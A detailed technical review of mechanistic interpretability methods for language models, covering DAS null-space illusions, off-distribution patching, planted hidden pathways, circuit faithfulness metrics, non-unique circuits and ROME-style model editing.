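MLP layers have many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Its output matrix therefore has a *null space* of at least 2,304 dimensions, in which changes to the neurons' activations have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues used this fact to test directions found by DAS. They removed the part of each direction that lies in the null space and patched along the rest. If the effect largely disappears, the original patch depended on differences that do not normally affect the model's output.

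They applied the test to indirect object identification (IOI), looking for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
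|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so for the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. That direction kept most of its effect, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect in the equivalent test. Patching the whole MLP activation made the right answer slightly stronger, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that this layer contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned.

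They expect to find such directions in any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one that later components read. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches in the residual stream, as they recommend, and chooses subspaces that share little information with one another instead of those with the largest patching effect.

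### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but object to calling the result an illusion. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, and that some of that variation will fall in a null space even when a representation is genuine.

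Their example is h₃ itself, whose direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2) without its null-space part. Patching along this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect, so the neuron that the network uses fails the test. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the original code does, gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes, contrary to their claim that rescaling would make the loss larger.

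But the mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes the test. This network has a single output, so both directions become the same once the null-space part is gone. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect and does better than h₃. The test can't identify the right neuron in this example. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component rarely determines the answer, and that three components with effects of this size would reverse it. In their second experiment, on factual recall, the learned directions did change the answer, and removing the null-space part again eliminated the effect. Wu and colleagues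 object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the model's own computation. The MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out, and patching one would expose its effect. The three-neuron network can be described this way, since Makelov and colleagues show that a rotation of the hidden layer gives the mixture the role of h₃. They consider cancellation unlikely in real models, because every MLP between the communicating components would need such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Either way, a successful patch shows that a direction can control the answer, but not that the model controls it that way on natural inputs.

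### How patching leaves the natural distribution

The activation (3, 2, 1) is *off-distribution*, meaning no natural input produces anything like it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce off-distribution activations.

They begin with a geometric argument. Suppose that the natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can produce (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

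√(r² + r²) = √2 r

This is about 41% beyond the edge. For any convex region other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, some swap produces a point outside the region, because the coordinates can vary independently only in such a box. Copying a whole activation avoids this problem at the patched location, but the combination of that activation with the rest of the run may still be new.

Grant and colleagues then measured three methods in Llama-based models of 7 and 8 billion parameters:

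- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two classes' average activations.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with an approximation built from a small number of learned directions.
- **Boundless DAS** is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than the baseline difference between natural samples. The measure was *Earth Mover's Distance* (EMD), which treats two sets of points as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other. For N natural activations hᵢ and N patched activations ĥⱼ, it is

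EMD = the minimum over all one-to-one pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖

where the sum runs over the pairs. For example, if the natural values are 0 and 2 and the patched values are 1 and 3, pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives an average distance of 1. The other pairing gives 2, so the EMD is 1. EMD compares whole sets, so it doesn't show which patches went wrong or whether the difference affected the computation.

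### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence *harmless* if it doesn't undermine the claim a researcher wants to make. The clearest case is a change that doesn't affect later layers, such as setting h₁ to an unusual value in the three-neuron network. A number's unusual size is also harmless if later layers respond only to its sign. Divergence is *pernicious* if it undermines the claim, for example by activating a *hidden pathway*, which is a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but influences the output after the intervention.

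One of their examples is a network that reads four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network answers "class A" if the three units add up to more than zero. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

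| Activation (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches give the expected answer, but the first works only through u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. A reader could not tell this from a success rate of 100%.

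Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation back into the region between natural class A activations. Here that removes the effect of the first patch, a result they take as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But this moves both patched activations to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero. The second patch therefore loses its effect too, although it worked through u₁, a unit the network also uses for natural class A inputs. That point lies halfway between two natural class A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A. So keeping an activation between natural ones doesn't guarantee that the network will process it normally.

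A hidden pathway can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context value and a third class, C. After the first patch, the network answers C once the context value exceeds 0.75. With the natural activations in the table, the threshold is at least 1.25. Tests with context values of 0.75 or less would not reveal this difference.

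To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a *counterfactual latent loss* to the DAS objective. For each patched activation ĥ, they average natural activations with the variable values that ĥ is supposed to have. If this average is h_CL, the full loss is

L = L_DAS + ε [½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)]

where ε sets the strength of the new term and cos is cosine similarity. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε lowered the EMD without lowering IIA. In a small synthetic classifier, they trained with only a version of the new term, restricted to the learned subspaces. This reduced the EMD from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%, and the learned alignment transferred better to unfamiliar classes. The loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, however, and a hidden pathway may need only a small change to activate it.

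### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, published in September, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They modified GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B with units of the form

activation = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP layer at the last token and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates them.

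Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

- **Silent:** the units write directly to the residual stream, for instance in a direction that favours one of the answers.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

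The two tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet", followed by "are") and gender ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he"). Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS. For models with planted units, they compared each result with the result when those units were switched off. They counted a successful intervention as a *wrong-mechanism success* if it no longer gave the expected answer with the units off.

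### Distance is a poor warning sign

One way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen evaluated each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a random other success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-mechanism successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted unit, while the normal route often needs a larger one. Reversing the measure wouldn't make it reliable, because the same distances scored 0.47 to 0.62 on agreement in the Pythia models.

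These results cast doubt on existing checks. Nadaf's software library flags a patch as pernicious if it has a large effect and its *Mahalanobis distance*, which is distance scaled by the natural spread in each direction, exceeds 2. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. The threshold is also questionable in high dimensions. A typical point from a 768-dimensional normal distribution has a distance of about √768, or 28, so nearly every point would exceed the threshold unless the distance were rescaled.

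*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a better check in its study of Gemma 3, comparing interventions at the token position of interest with the same interventions at the next position. Both sets of interventions moved the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the effect, but a hidden pathway could still respond at one position and not the other.

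### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its normal range on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and measure the logit difference in favour of the answer it produces.
3. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its normal range, and measure the logit difference in favour of the same answer.
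4. Divide the drop by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If there is no drop, HPC is zero.

Suppose the logit difference in favour of the intervention's answer is 3 under the intervention but −1 in the clamped run. If the median is 4, HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so activity outside normal ranges supplied as much support for that answer as a typical natural prompt does.

The table shows the AUROC for HPC and for distance from the fitted surface. For the last column, Liu and Chen also moved the later neurons' joint activation towards nearby natural combinations before clamping.

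| Model and task | Distance, all versions | HPC: silent, hijack, distributed | HPC: in-range | HPC with projection: in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
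| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC scores 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushes individual neurons outside their normal ranges. Clamping removes this kind of activity, so Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. Clamping the silent units does almost the same thing as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen identified wrong-mechanism successes. The scores are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions, GPT-2's scores on gender for these three versions fell to between 0.68 and 0.77.

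Clamping mostly fails the in-range version of the test, which is the harder one. Projection helps in the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the gender task its results stay close to chance in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### DAS finds the planted routes

DAS searches for directions that produce the expected answer, so it can also find hidden pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on a gender task in models with planted silent, hijack or distributed units. In 81% to 100% of its successes, the planted units supplied more than half of the support for the answer. On an agreement task, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but in 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

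*Restricted DAS* cannot use the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, and in most of these successes the planted units again supplied most of the support. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism when an easier route is available.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for pushing later MLP activations away from natural ones. For ordinary DAS on gender, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Restricted DAS also succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92% to 100% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on planted units.

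### How common are hidden pathways in unmodified models?

The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. To look for natural examples, Liu and Chen counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1 in the unmodified models. They added IOI as a third task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

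Restricted DAS also seemed safe in Pythia-6.9B. When it excluded the ordinary DAS direction and just one main direction of variation, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. The model's normal signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes exceeded the threshold, both with one main direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). On gender, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, while IOI had none. All these cases came from interventions at the final token that pushed normally active neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no way to confirm from an unmodified model that the route is abnormal. Later components may also respond to the clamping itself, which can make HPC too high.

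The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways. In the models with planted units, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the silent, hijack and distributed versions, but at most 2.6% for the in-range version. The threshold would therefore almost always miss a natural pathway that depends on an unusual combination of ordinary values.

HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it misses pathways through attention or at other positions. Missing attention may matter more. *Whose Effect Is It?* examined places in unmodified models where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect but a direction learned by DAS still changed the output. These effects were mostly small and came largely through changes in later attention weights.

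## Does a set of components that reproduces a behaviour explain it?

A single patch tests one component or direction. To account for a whole behaviour, researchers use many such tests to identify a circuit, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the model can still do the task. A circuit that passes is sufficient for the task under that ablation. But small networks and language models both contain many circuits that pass the same test, which weakens the case for any one of them as the explanation.

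### From single effects to a circuit

Wang and colleagues assembled the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by hand. Automated methods represent the model as a graph, in which an edge connects each component to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately. There are three main ways to choose among them:

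- **Pruning.** *ACDC*, a widely used method, works backwards from the output. It replaces what one edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.
- **Ranking.** Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge, and the researcher keeps those with the largest estimates.
- **Learning a mask.** The researcher gives each edge an adjustable weight, then trains the weights to preserve the behaviour while switching off as many edges as possible.

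Ranking edges does not account for interactions between them. The result of pruning depends on the order of removal, because each removal affects the next measurement. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

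### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C keeps its normal activations. Let m(M) be the value for the full model and m(∅) the value when everything is ablated. If M∖C is everything outside the circuit, then

Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Size = |C| / |M|

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses the first two formulas. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness score is 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task. *Minimality* means the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, and is usually measured by the circuit's size.

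Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of the contributions of its ten components. P contributes 3, Q contributes 1, R contributes 4, N contributes −4, and the other six contribute nothing. The full model's logit difference is therefore 4. An ablated component contributes 0, so m(∅), the logit difference with all ten ablated, is 0.

| Circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness | Completeness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
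| P | 3 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| P, Q | 4 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| R | 4 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| P, Q, R | 8 | 200% | −100% | 30% |
| P, Q, R, N | 4 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The circuit of P, Q and R scores 200% because it leaves out N, which lowers the full model's preference for the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Two other circuits, {P, Q} and {R}, both score 100% even though they have no component in common. {R} is the smallest circuit with that score, although all four components are active in the full model.

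Whether 200% is a good score depends on the researcher's aim. In the circuit track of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues separate two aims by measuring faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds with a fraction k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Methods score higher on CPR when they find components that help the model produce the answer. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. If the full model's performance is set at 100%, a set of components that reaches 200% does as badly on CMD as one that reaches 0%.

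### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their results in the same way. They then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Some reasonable changes to this test raised the score and others lowered it.

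| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| ablate the edges outside the circuit, not the nodes | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| use values from single sentences, not averages | lower, though the difference is statistically clear only for nodes |
| average over more reference sentences | higher |
| ablate without regard to the token positions the circuit specifies | lower |
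| compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

The first change matters most for the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads. Node ablation leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including those that aren't in the circuit. Edge ablation at the specified positions is therefore the closest test of their hypothesis. It gave a score far from 100%. The size of the reference set probably matters because an average over a few sentences still contains information about the particular names in them. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template.

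The score also varied between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, to show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. One edge carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge is therefore unnecessary when ablation replaces its value with one from another input, but essential when ablation sets the value to zero, which removes the positions. Both results are correct, but working out positions is part of the task only under zero ablation. For IOI, the choice between zero and mean ablation similarly determines whether deciding to output a name is part of the task.

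### Testing what the components compute

A faithfulness test treats a circuit as a list of parts, so it can't detect a correct list with wrong descriptions. *Causal scrubbing*, which dates from 2022, tests the descriptions as well:

1. For each component, state which property of the input its activation represents.
2. Replace the activation with its value on a random input that shares this property. For components that supposedly don't matter, use any random input.
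3. Apply the same rule to the inputs of each component, working backwards from the output, and compare the average loss with that of the unaltered model.

If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should barely affect the loss. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the prompts.

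Suppose the network that adds three numbers receives (1, 2, 3), and the hypothesis is that one unit stores the sum of the first two. The first two numbers of (2, 1, 9) have the same sum, so replacing the unit's activation with its activation on that input should leave the answer at 6. If the hypothesis were that the unit stores only the first number, the replacement could also come from (1, 5, 9). If the unit actually stores the sum, it would then hold 6, the network would answer 9, and the hypothesis would fail. An ordinary circuit test would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both include the same unit.

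But the hypothesis that the unit stores both numbers separately would pass, because it permits only sources in which both numbers match those in the original prompt. Scrubbing can reject a description that omits information the model uses, but not one that includes information the model doesn't use. Errors on different prompts can also cancel in the average loss. Miller and colleagues left out the full version, which treats every path through the network separately, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

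### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests can single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit by deleting all the nodes and edges outside it. They kept the circuits that still gave the correct answer for every input.

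They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer. For every neuron, they listed the ways to divide its activations into 0 and 1 so that it acted as a logic gate on the neurons before it. If several gates fitted, they followed each possibility separately.

The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation. Starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might implement it also gave many answers, much as the flexible alignment maps did.

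These counts may overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has to get only four outputs right. The search also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an unnecessary connection. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to perform far more tasks than that with the same components.

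Larger models contain many more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid circuits to disappear in larger models has to show why.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

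Chen and colleagues looked for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by learning one mask and then penalising the next for reusing its edges. They found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, that share only 96. Each circuit always ranked the right name above the wrong one when all edges outside it were set to zero. Over 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

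Both circuits also appeared complete, since the model did no better than chance when either one was removed. Without A, it got 46% of the prompts right, although it still contained 1,193 of B's edges. Either B needs the 96 edges that were removed with A, or other edges interfere with B, as N does with R in the ten-component example. A good completeness score therefore doesn't rule out a second circuit.

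Part of this variety comes from a lenient criterion, which only compares the probabilities of two names. When Chen and colleagues used another mask-learning method with a similar objective, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required circuits to match the full model's distribution over all tokens, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, so the circuits still differed widely.

They also found a three-edge circuit that got 86.7% of the prompts right. It runs from the input to MLP 0, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover. In the isolated circuit, the head receives nothing through its queries and keys, so it presumably attends evenly to every token. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" only once, which would favour "Mary". If so, the circuit solves the task by a route that contributes little to the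 full model's answer.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't necessary. They separated the prompts by the order of the names and found good circuits for each order without the three edges. But if the order is fixed, the right answer is always the first name, or always the second, so a circuit no longer has to detect which name is repeated. When they kept both orders together and excluded the three edges, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

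Discovery methods can also select different components for the same behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compared six methods on IOI. One of them, CD-T, selected 15 components that scored at least 0.89 on two tests of faithfulness but included none of the attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. However, 12 of the 15 were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not try to describe, and this weakens the evidence that the two results conflict.

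### Different edges, similar function

Two circuits can have different edges and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits.

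The circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges than two from different bands, but the difference was at most 3.2 percentage points. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38% on average.

To test for specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added edges' average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of their gain on the condition they came from, whereas edges that performed a computation specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy. The edges common to all five conditions included many previous-token heads and induction heads, the two kinds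 of head known to contribute to copying.

A control experiment showed that the method can tell different mechanisms apart. The researchers trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and using a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six models. Edges from one rule's circuit then gave no benefit on the other rule.

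Another of their tests is less informative. They swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the answer followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. But these results come from the layers where swapping worked best, mostly near the end of the model, where the vector may already contain the answer. The swap could then succeed regardless of how the model found it.

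The study also confirms that scores depend on what the ablation preserves. Keeping every outgoing edge of a component in the common core, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. For the IOI circuit, by contrast, Miller and colleagues got higher scores from edge ablation than from node ablation. Researchers therefore can't convert one kind of score into the other with a standard correction.

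### Comparing circuits with chance

We would learn little about a model from a faithful circuit if almost any set of edges of the same size could do the task. Random circuits usually do much worse. Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of the same size. *MechRL* (2026) makes the same comparison and reports that random replacements are unfaithful. Random circuits can still score above zero, as in *Query Circuits* (2025), where they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

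MIB compares discovery methods with random rankings of the edges. It also tests whether a method finds the right edges, using a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. The last column below gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge from this circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
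| random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| the same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| attribution patching of nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Most methods reproduce the full model's behaviour far better than chance. But exact patching, which has the best score on GPT-2 small, does worse than random on the known circuit in a different model. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and exact patching, like the other ranking methods, ignores interactions. The comparison shows that a method's faithfulness on one model is a poor guide to whether it finds the right edges in another, but not that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong.

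Faithfulness can also mislead within a single model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task, and the more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on held-out prompts.

### Circuits of neurons

Some recent circuits use much smaller parts. Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000 MLP neurons. They found that about 200 of these neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness when they replaced the others with their averages.

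They also examined what neurons do when the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 neurons with large estimated effects, they selected 23 and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels.

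This is better evidence about function than a faithfulness score, because each label predicts a particular kind of wrong answer. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful, and they chose the intervention strength separately for each group. Both choices make success more likely. A stricter test would fix the labels and strengths in advance and try them on new questions.

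### What non-uniqueness rules out

These results count against the claim that a circuit's edges are the only ones that can support a behaviour. They don't refute a claim about the computation if different circuits perform the same one. For copying, circuits with different edges work on one another's prompts and share the same kinds of heads. This supports the claim that the model finds an earlier occurrence of the sequence and copies the token that followed it. That computation is then the explanation, and any one list of edges is a sample of the connections that can support it.

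The same reasoning can't yet settle the IOI case, because circuits A and B give the same answers but may not both detect the repeated name and then suppress it. Researchers could look for a component in each circuit that represents which name is repeated, then swap its activation between prompts. If both circuits responded in the same way, their different edges would matter less. If only one responded, the circuits would be different mechanisms, and researchers would need further tests to measure how much each contributes in the full model.

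Describing the algorithm instead of the edges doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, since each XOR circuit had hundreds of interpretations. If two interpretations predict different results for some intervention, that intervention can rule out at least one of them. If they predict the same results for every intervention, choosing between them may be a matter of convenience. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. They note that a pragmatist could accept several explanations if each helps predict or control the model.

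## Does a large effect show where a model should be edited or steered?

*Model editing* changes a model's weights to alter something it has learned, and *steering* adds a vector to its activations while it runs. Researchers often choose where to edit or steer based on causal effects, then treat success as confirmation that they found the right place. Experiments since 2023 have cast doubt on both practices.

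### From causal tracing to an edited fact

Causal tracing by Meng and colleagues had pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject (for example, the last token of "The Space Needle"). They then restored the residual stream at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such contrast. The model's answer therefore depends on how the middle MLP layers process the subject.

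"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that each middle MLP layer receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. Under this hypothesis, attention in later layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of these middle layers could store any given fact.

To test this, they built an editing method called *ROME* (rank-one model editing). It treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table, in which the neurons' activations are a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

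1. Average the neurons' activations at the subject's last token over texts with different random beginnings. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for an MLP output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it maps k* to v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* cancels the fraction and leaves v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to the other stored values as small as possible.

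After edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one for all edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the original answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, close to where the tracing effects were largest. Meng and colleagues took this match to confirm that the middle MLP layers store the facts. But they had averaged both tracing effects and edit success over many facts.

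### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares tracing results with editing success for individual facts. If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, editing layer 17 should work better for a fact that traces to layer 17 than for one that traces to layer 5.

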